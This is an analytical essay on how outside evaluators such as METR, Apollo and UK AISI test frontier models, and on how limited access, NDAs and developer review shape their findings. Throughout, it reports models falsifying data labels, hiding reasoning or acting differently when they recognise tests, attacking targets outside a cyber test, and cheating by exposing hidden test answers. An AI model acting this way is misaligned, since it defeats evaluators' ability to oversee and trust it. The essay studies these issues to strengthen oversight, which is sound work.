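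Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators do unrestricted white-box work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit sites. Such a room protects the weights and gives evaluators more freedom than an API, but a small evaluator would have to send some of its few specialists there for every test.

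These schemes mainly protect the developer. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", which arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's API, where the developer could record them. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used only a "semi-private" set of questions to test o3 and kept their fully private set away from OpenAI's API.

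Three methods might protect both sides' secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a test while hiding the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. But in an early demonstration, the enclave handled only simple benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but existing proposals assume that the developer can see the whole audit. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

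### What evaluators can do without permission

Evaluators can study open-weight models, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR assessed, in almost any way they like, including fine-tuning them and examining their activations. Researchers also use open models to develop methods for closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers first designed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of open models.

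In 2023 the best open models were often too weak for this kind of research. One researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted to study how models use a symbol such as *x* to stand for a word. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them to learn how models do it.

The gap has since become much smaller. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four to seven months, that lag would mean the leading models can handle tasks about 1.3 to 2.8 times as long as V4 can. That is close enough for much research on how models deceive and how they recognise tests. The gap between V4 and the strongest unreleased models may be larger, and evaluators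 still need enough computing power to run and fine-tune a large open model.

Evaluators can also test a closed model after release. They can measure its abilities and look for ways past its safeguards, and they don't need the developer's approval to publish. But they usually can't see the raw chain of thought or remove the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them.

Evaluators can use open models in place of closed ones to answer general questions about AI models, such as whether a probe can detect deception at all. But open models are a poor substitute for testing a particular closed model, because models from different developers are trained differently and may acquire different aims. Testing open models or released products also doesn't show how a developer uses its unreleased models, or whether its staff would notice if one misbehaved.

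## How does limited access weaken an evaluator's findings?

An evaluator can run a model thousands of times and still learn little about how it will behave in real use, as happened to Apollo with two leading models in 2026. METR could not reliably measure the abilities of a third model, even with much better access. Developers could have prevented some of these problems by giving more access, but others came from the tests or the models themselves.

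### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and could see the model's chain of thought on two of those days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested a near-final version in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. In one, which involved labelling data for a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, did so in 36 of 100 (36%).

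The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing window was so short.

Apollo could not tell whether Astra mentioned being tested more often than Sol, the model it seemed to improve on. Making that comparison required access to Sol's chain of thought, which METR had but Apollo did not. Apollo could compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5, which mentioned being tested in 27.7% of samples, compared with 41.1% for Astra at a high reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

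Astra's remarks about being tested cannot fully account for the drop in falsified labels. Even if half of the 10,000 runs contained such a remark and all 17 cases of falsification came from the other half, the rate in that half would be only 0.34%. Most likely, either Astra really was less inclined to falsify data or it recognised the test in many more runs than its reasoning showed, but Apollo could not tell which.

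OpenAI's own tests make it hard to rule out that Astra recognised when it was being tested without saying so. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's, more often empty or nearly empty, and less likely to mention misbehaviour. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, but Astra may not need complex reasoning to recognise a test.

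More runs would not have settled the matter. Apollo had already run the labelling task 30,000 times, including 20,000 runs in which it explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing in those 20,000. With more time, Apollo could have followed up such clues by building more realistic versions of the task, or by editing suspicion out of the model's reasoning to see whether the falsification returned, as researchers had done with o3.

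Evaluation awareness can also weaken evidence of bad behaviour. The UK's AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tests in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. But it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of real danger. AISI was still investigating this, and noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds in real incidents, so a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may still do harm.

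### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and sees no bad acts. If the model's true rate of bad acts is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

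The evaluator then reads the model's reasoning and finds remarks about being tested in 46% of the runs, about the middle of Astra's range. If it sets those 138 runs aside, 162 remain, and the upper bound rises to just under 1.9%. It would need about 556 runs in total to bring the bound back down to 1%, which is easy with high request limits.

Unspoken awareness is a bias, and more runs don't remove it. Suppose the model commits the bad act in 5% of real cases but never in a test, and that it recognises every test while remarking on only 46% of them. The evaluator will then see no bad acts however long it continues:

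| Runs | Runs left after setting aside 46% | 95% upper bound | True rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 162 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1,620 | 0.19% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 16,200 | 0.019% | 5% |

If the model recognises every test, extra runs only make the wrong answer look more precise, but they help if some tests fool it. If it recognised 95% of them, it would mistake 15 of the first 300 runs for real use, and the evaluator would still have a 46% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In 3,000 runs, it would mistake 150 for real use, and the evaluator would almost certainly see it misbehave. A modest improvement in realism can therefore help more than a large increase in the number of runs.

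Realistic tests take a lot of work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They started with Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the computer while another is tested. Its simulations were often unconvincing, so they inspected the requests that Anthropic's coding tool sends to the company's servers and built a close imitation of the tool, Claude Code. They then asked the models to tell AISI's real coding sessions from simulated sessions with the same tasks. Most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

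But the models still took the sabotage scenarios for tests more often than they did real sessions. Some tasks, such as weakening the training of the model's own successor, are suspicious even in a convincing environment. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion of the task itself may not harm a test if the same task would also raise suspicion in real use. That argument is little help with high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, because there is no real use to compare with.

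Measuring awareness also involves choices that can change the result. When a model becomes suspicious, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. If the model voices suspicion in the first version but not the second, an evaluator could count that conversation either way. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the last version, any version and the average across versions. An evaluator with three days may not have time to check how much such choices affect the findings.

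### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo had already faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic gave it early access to one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. According to a summary that Apollo helped write for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), preliminary tests found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often voiced awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo believed that learning much more would require substantial new experiments that would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

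The system card came out on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. Even the full twelve days would probably have been too short to design new tests, which usually takes evaluators at least three weeks. Apollo was also working on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and its list of evaluations, *A Science of Scheming*, dates those results to 5 February too. Apollo did not mention its workload as a reason, but its evaluations team had only eleven people a few months earlier.

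AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and published its findings. It saw no sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it a test and a real session side by side, it identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Because the new model was better at recognising tests but less likely to say so, a low rate of such mentions is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Apollo found a high rate in the same model, probably because its scenarios looked more like tests.

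AISI listed the limits of its tests alongside the results. This told readers more than Apollo's decision to give no assessment, but it also made it easier to mistake the result for a finding that the model was safe. According to METR's (2026) review, Anthropic's later report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 cited external testing as part of the evidence that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. AISI's tests gave this claim some support, but Apollo's could not.

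An online critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, argues that Anthropic treated Apollo's failure as a minor procedural matter when it should have raised the alarm. This is partly right, because the loss of an outside check left Anthropic relying mainly on its own assessment of Opus 4.6's alignment. But the failure was not a sign that the model was dangerous, since Apollo had found nothing seriously wrong.

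Anthropic could also run tests that Apollo could not. When it suppressed an internal signal that Opus 4.6 uses to distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation, misbehaviour rose moderately, to a rate above that of an unaltered Opus 4.5. Most of the increase came from helping with misuse and obeying harmful instructions. Ordinary tests may therefore make Opus 4.6 look safer than it is. Anthropic suggested that the model may instead use suspicion to recognise misuse, and would be just as suspicious of a real attempt.

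White-box access reduced the bias but did not remove it. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, suppressing the same signal nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. Signs of unspoken awareness became less common but were still fairly frequent. The model hardly ever misbehaved in that test, whether or not the signal was suppressed, so Anthropic still could not be sure how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

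### A measurement spoiled by cheating

METR faced few of Apollo's limitations when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint and the raw chain of thought. But the model cheated so often that METR still could not produce a robust estimate of its time horizon.

Some of the cheating was elaborate. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such runs don't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating. Counting them as failures makes METR's estimate too low if the model could have, and counting them as successes makes it too high if the model couldn't.

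The choice mattered so much because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. When METR counted cheating as failure, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

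Access to a model's reasoning can help an evaluator detect cheating, but not learn how the model would have done in an honest attempt. To learn that, METR would need tasks that are harder to exploit, or instructions that make cheating less likely. METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks affected how often Sol cheated. Improving them takes skilled staff, and OpenAI could not have solved the problem by giving METR more access.

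METR was somewhat reassured that the model, Sol, misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra fitted that description two months later. It falsified far fewer labels than Sol, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. But if evaluators count visible misbehaviour against a model and also treat its absence as suspicious, no result can reassure them. They need evidence that would look different for a well-behaved model and one that deceives carefully.

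OpenAI had some evidence of this kind from 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff's past use of AI. It had Sol and Astra each continue the work in a simulation, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra showed evaluation awareness in only 9.6% of the tasks, and it still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness. Because the tasks came from real work, this is better evidence of a real improvement than Apollo could obtain in three days. It is not conclusive, because the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought and Astra's had become less revealing. An outside evaluator could not have repeated the test without OpenAI's internal records.

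### Which weaknesses better access would cure

A shortage of time is the easiest limit for developers to fix, though a longer evaluation may delay a release. Testing windows have not steadily lengthened. METR said it lacked the access to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude properly in its early work on them. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also limited how many requests evaluators could make, though it allowed them more than ordinary customers. METR measured o3's ability to act on its own and its tendency to exploit flaws in tests. Later that year METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo had only three days with Astra.

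Developers can also keep evaluators from testing the wrong checkpoint by giving them the final one. The choice of checkpoint can matter a great deal. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and found that some scored highest on tests of biological and chemical risks and others on tests of cybersecurity or autonomy. To be cautious, it used the highest score from any version. An evaluator with only one early snapshot can't compare versions in this way. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied, but that result alone could not show how deceptive the released model was.

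The final checkpoint exists only shortly before release, however, so evaluators who wait for it have less time to test it. A sensible compromise is to do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one. AISI did its main work on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

Seeing the raw chain of thought would have let Apollo compare Astra's awareness with Sol's. AISI had the same problem in its case study, where it could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. But this kind of access is becoming less valuable. When Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as if for an audience. Apollo reports that when asked whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".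 A model that writes for its evaluators may leave out what they most need to know. Access to activations could help, though Anthropic's blackmail test suggests that it would not fully solve this problem.

Evaluators often lack context that internal data can supply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR would have had little basis for disagreeing without the private version of the risk report and the extensive non-public data it had seen.

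Even extensive data can leave a question unanswered. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. More access could not have removed this difficulty, because the developer shared it.

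Better access does not fix a test that is too easy or measures the wrong thing. Argon nearly reached the maximum score on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage research, and did better than people. Apollo could therefore say that the model was at least that capable, but not how much more capable it was. METR's latest study of AI research abilities used only public models, so METR did not depend on developers for early access. Kinniment and colleagues still reported that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

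Some tests fail for reasons other than limited access. In 2024 Apollo judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, partly because it was poor at reasoning about itself and others while acting as an agent. Apollo assumed that scheming required these abilities. A year later, it reported that its tests of scheming's precursors had limited power to predict the results of its direct tests. No amount of access to GPT-4o would have revealed that weakness, because Apollo had to compare results across several models to find it.

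### Testing to a release schedule

Apollo Research lists tests of five OpenAI releases between 5 February and 3 September 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. If it spent three weeks on each, it would have four or five weeks between them to design better tests. It also evaluated models from Anthropic and Meta during those months. An evaluator in this position is likely to reuse its existing tests, even when it knows that models recognise them.

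METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may measure some models well after their release and skip others entirely. It must also build harder tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*. A new set in January raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but five months later this was still not enough to measure Sol well.

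Developers also work under time pressure, which led Anthropic to use Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this work to influence its own evaluation, and that hurried teams might accept changes to the software that they did not fully understand. It considered the risk low in this case. An outside evaluator with only a few days has even more reason to let a model do such work.

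Findings also go out of date quickly. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had been training a new internal model with unprecedented test scores since 28 August, six days before it published Apollo's results on Astra. According to the commentary, OpenAI had started using the new model on a famous mathematics problem by 1 September. Apollo's findings therefore did not cover the strongest model that OpenAI was using when it published them.

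An evaluator can't always correct an old measurement. When METR introduced new tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives as one reason that some of the others were no longer publicly available. If an evaluator discovers a flaw in a test after a developer withdraws the model, it may never find out how much the flaw affected the result.

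METR has responded by depending less on individual releases. Its assessments of whole companies, which it announced in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), also draw on real incidents and past trends. This gives METR more control over its timetable, but its findings can still be delayed. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the review covered.

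## What do developers ask for in return for access?

Developers usually set conditions for sharing unreleased models and confidential documents. The evaluator signs an NDA, shows the developer its report before publication, removes anything the developer considers too sensitive, and uses what it learns only for the agreed work. The developer can also choose not to invite it again. These conditions protect real secrets, but each can affect what an evaluator tests, concludes or publishes. METR has removed or reworded small amounts of text to satisfy developers. It says it has never changed a conclusion for them, but admits holding back in other ways to maintain good relations.

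### The usual terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. In one of these contracts, the evaluator's own results and the terms of the contract are confidential, as is whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. An evaluator that signs such a contract may need permission to tell readers what it agreed to.

An NDA can also keep evaluators from sharing findings with each other, so each may dismiss as a fluke something that both have seen. During its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received permission to ask Apollo what it had observed in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.

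The most important findings may be the hardest to publish. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts, a model's outputs stay confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the time the evaluator wants to publish. Suppose an early checkpoint sabotages code in 5% of runs and the released version does so in 0.1%. OpenAI would have much stronger grounds for withholding the first figure, though it might be the only hint that training had hidden the problem instead of fixing it. The same restriction would cover a model that a developer uses internally and never releases. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, the newest models would by then complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long.

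Evaluators must also get OpenAI's written approval before they publish their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The review can catch real mistakes, but facts and interpretation are hard to separate. If an evaluator writes that a model concealed an error, the developer may reply that the model merely failed to mention it, and only the developer may have the records that would show which is right. An evaluator that expects this argument may choose the weaker wording in its first draft, and there would then be no record that the review had influenced it.

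Redactions can make a report misleading even if each one is reasonable. If a report has ten confidential details that reflect well on a developer and ten that reflect badly, and the developer removes one of the first kind and four of the second, readers see nine good details and six bad ones. Redactions can also leave readers with a conclusion but no evidence for it. For example, METR's finding of low risk for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on its 20-hour upper bound for future time horizons. METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, but it could say only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to the assumptions behind that bound.

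The terms in OpenAI's excerpts allow evaluators to use their results for research, subject to approval, but not commercially. Under such terms, an evaluator that also sells a monitoring product, as Apollo does, could not use the results to improve it. METR says its own rules require staff to base any comment about a developer on public information alone. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they can't casually say that a company's public claim is misleading if they know this from confidential work.

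A developer doesn't need a contract to stop inviting an evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may propose tests the developer will readily accept, or put off an awkward question until next time. The developer's choice of evaluators can also bias the published record, even if every evaluator is honest. Some evaluators' methods will happen to find more problems than others', and a developer that keeps inviting only the evaluators that find fewer will collect mostly favourable reports.

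### METR's early work and its reports on OpenAI's models

METR had no formal access commitments from any developer when it published its statement on auditing in 2024. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings, and nobody formally expected its results to affect decisions to release models. METR wanted evaluators to have formal arrangements with developers, but did not think it had to become an auditor to succeed. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, developers or other evaluators could also use.

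The statement corrected a common misunderstanding. AI Lab Watch complained in a 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had ongoing relationships with developers that gave it access to models before release. Beth Barnes said METR wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the developers and would warn the public of anything really concerning. People who believed this would have found METR's silence reassuring, even though METR might have had no access.

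By 2025 METR was publishing detailed reports on OpenAI's unreleased models, but OpenAI reviewed the reports first. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR removed from its report on GPT-5: details and exact wording from a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR sent to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The missing extracts are probably the greatest loss to other researchers, who could have used them to check how METR interpreted the model's reasoning.

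In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR reports that it made no change it considered problematic. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

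This right covered METR's main conclusions, which depended partly on test scores and reports of internal incidents that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI could fall back on the contract if the people who made the informal understanding left or if the findings were more damaging. The involvement of communications staff is another reason for caution, because they manage the company's reputation, and its lawyers and engineers can identify secrets without their help.

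### Redactions in the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic can redact text from the report and ask METR to redact text from the review. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions to its first report on sabotage risk. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. It marked each redaction in the report.

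METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified. However, METR had relied on some of the redacted evidence about differences in ability between models, so it recommended that Anthropic publish a summary of that evidence. Anthropic did so and asked for no changes to METR's review.

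METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of questions, such as whether training had penalised the model for reasoning about deception. Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before finishing the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Confidential access therefore exposed a mistake that the public could not have found, but readers still have to trust METR about the other answers.

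METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6 from which Anthropic had redacted five passages. Anthropic attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the reason given for the fifth redaction should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

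This time, Anthropic's check also led METR to reword one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The criticism was apparently that the changes might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to be much evidence about the newer one. METR disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

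Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none was published. This was only weak protection, because they would not have known whether Anthropic had vetoed the review or METR had failed to finish it. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not veto them.

Anthropic had the same veto when METR published a much harsher review in May 2026, but it requested no redactions. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given answers that suggested more risk, and Anthropic had contacted them for clarification. According to METR, Anthropic disclosed in confidential correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published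 this and wrote that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

This is the best evidence that a developer's veto has not suppressed embarrassing findings. Anthropic also kept working with METR, which published two reviews of the company's next risk report in the autumn. But METR had still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in May, as it had in October 2025 and March 2026, because other evidence indicated that the risk was very low. So it is uncertain whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

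Revisions can also make a review milder than the evaluator's first impression. An early draft of the 2025 review contained 17 minor and six significant criticisms, but the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic improved its report in response. In March 2026 METR dropped six minor and two significant criticisms after Anthropic revised its report, and listed the dropped criticisms in an appendix. These improvements were an achievement for METR, but someone who reads only the final version may overestimate how well the developer reasons without outside help. In May METR published both its original and its updated review, and recommended the original.

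### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained more editorial freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Six months earlier, METR had announced that it would combine its assessments of individual companies into a judgement about the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the public report ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

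METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models. After METR wrote its private reports, the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report using what they approved.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them this was notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

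The companies still controlled much of the evidence, because each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR stated in the report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text. A reader who disagreed with METR about what was important would not know what else was missing.

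A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Such departures could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, two have serious problems, and one of those two leaves after reading its private report. The public report would then show serious problems at one company in nine (11%) instead of two in ten (20%). The four companies named in METR's report evidently stayed, but readers would probably not know if a fifth had joined and left.

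METR said that its need for good relations with companies had affected the pilot, and gave the silent exit as one example. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

Leaving out weak claims is good practice, and would bias the report only if METR was more willing to keep weak claims that favoured a company than ones that counted against it. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because a government or customer would want to know which company was most exposed to a rogue deployment, and a company with poor monitoring has less reason to improve if its results are hard to distinguish from its competitors'. But the companies might not have joined a pilot that ranked them.

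METR stood by its conclusions and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

The table compares the terms of METR's main projects with developers and the changes METR disclosed. The terms did not steadily improve. OpenAI had no right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, but a month later METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the Sol evaluation.

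| Work | Developer's power over publication | Changes METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings | |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Review before publication | Removal of checklist details, reasoning extracts and some background |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | None |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | Rewording of one minor criticism |
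| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | None |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Approval of non-public information only | Removal of some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the whole post | None that METR considered problematic |

### Interference and self-restraint

The documented interference is minor. Developers had METR withhold some details and reword one criticism. They also held legal powers that they are not known to have used. METR has not reported that any company threatened to withdraw access, demanded a different conclusion or left the pilot.

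METR's own restraint probably affected its work more than companies' demands did. No company is known to have demanded that METR avoid comparisons or readily accept redactions. METR made these choices because it wanted companies to take part and keep working with it. One reader commented under METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a reasonable inference, since METR cannot assess a company's internal agents without the company's cooperation, but the company can release its models without METR. However, METR's dependence on companies does not show that it reached a wrong conclusion.

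Nearly all the evidence comes from METR, which has been unusually open about its terms. A less candid evaluator could make the same compromises without outsiders knowing. Effective pressure is also hard to document, because an evaluator may never propose a test or a sentence that it expects to cause trouble with the developer. METR wrote three reports on Chinese models without any company's involvement. A difference in tone between those and its other reports would be weak evidence of pressure, because the Chinese models were weaker and METR had no confidential evidence about them.

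### Does an evaluator lend developers credibility they have not earned?

Critics fear that developers gain trust by inviting evaluators but setting terms that prevent a thorough or fully public assessment. A developer can truthfully write that METR or Apollo tested its model, and many readers will take this as a sign that the model is safe. They may not know that the test lasted three days or that the developer's lawyers had to approve the report. Barnes said in 2024 that METR did not want to "accidentally safety-wash", or make a company look safer than it was.

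Evaluators reply that partial access is better than none if they disclose its limits. METR needed confidential information from Anthropic to find the mistake about training pressure, which Anthropic then corrected, and the miscounted survey response, which METR told the public about. METR also argues that such projects let evaluators and developers try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. If METR had refused to work until a developer offered ideal terms, it might have learned much less about how to assess a company.

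The reply is convincing for people who read METR's reports, because METR states its limits clearly and has criticised the companies it works with. It is weaker for people who see only a line in a system card. Even in AI safety, many people misunderstood METR's position in 2024, so customers and politicians are unlikely to understand it better. Developers' summaries of outside tests therefore need the same warnings as the evaluators' reports.

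The reply also assumes that an evaluator who refuses a developer's terms will get no access. If the developer badly wanted the evaluator's name in its system card, the evaluator could refuse and perhaps get better terms. METR seems to have had some room to negotiate, since four competing companies agreed to a public report that none of them could veto. On the evidence so far, METR's partial access has done more good than harm, because it led to specific corrections and METR published the conditions. Access under secret terms, with no right to publish criticism, would be much harder to defend.

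### Safeguards for evaluators

Evaluators have the most power to set terms before they start work, when they can still walk away without wasting weeks of testing. An evaluator can ask for a contract that limits the developer's review to confidential information and factual errors, sets a deadline for objections, and leaves the conclusions to the evaluator. The one-week notice for the *Frontier Risk Report* is a useful model. If the developer says informally that it will not interfere with conclusions, it should be willing to put this in the contract. The evaluator should also have the right to announce that the evaluation has begun, and to say so if the developer later blocks publication. METR now publishes its principles for working with AI companies, so a developer can read them before inviting METR.

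A report should state what access the evaluator had, for how long, what it asked for and did not get, and who had to approve the text. METR's report on Sol does much of this near the top. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. A short statement that the developer could quote in its system card would also help, because many people will never open the full report.

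Evaluators can disclose redactions without revealing the redacted content. They can mark where text is missing, give the reason, and say whether it affected a conclusion, as METR did for Anthropic's reports. They could also publish the total number of redactions, including those they consider unimportant. Readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* would then have known how many supporting details the companies had removed. If a developer revises its own report during the review, the evaluator can publish its original criticisms alongside the final ones.

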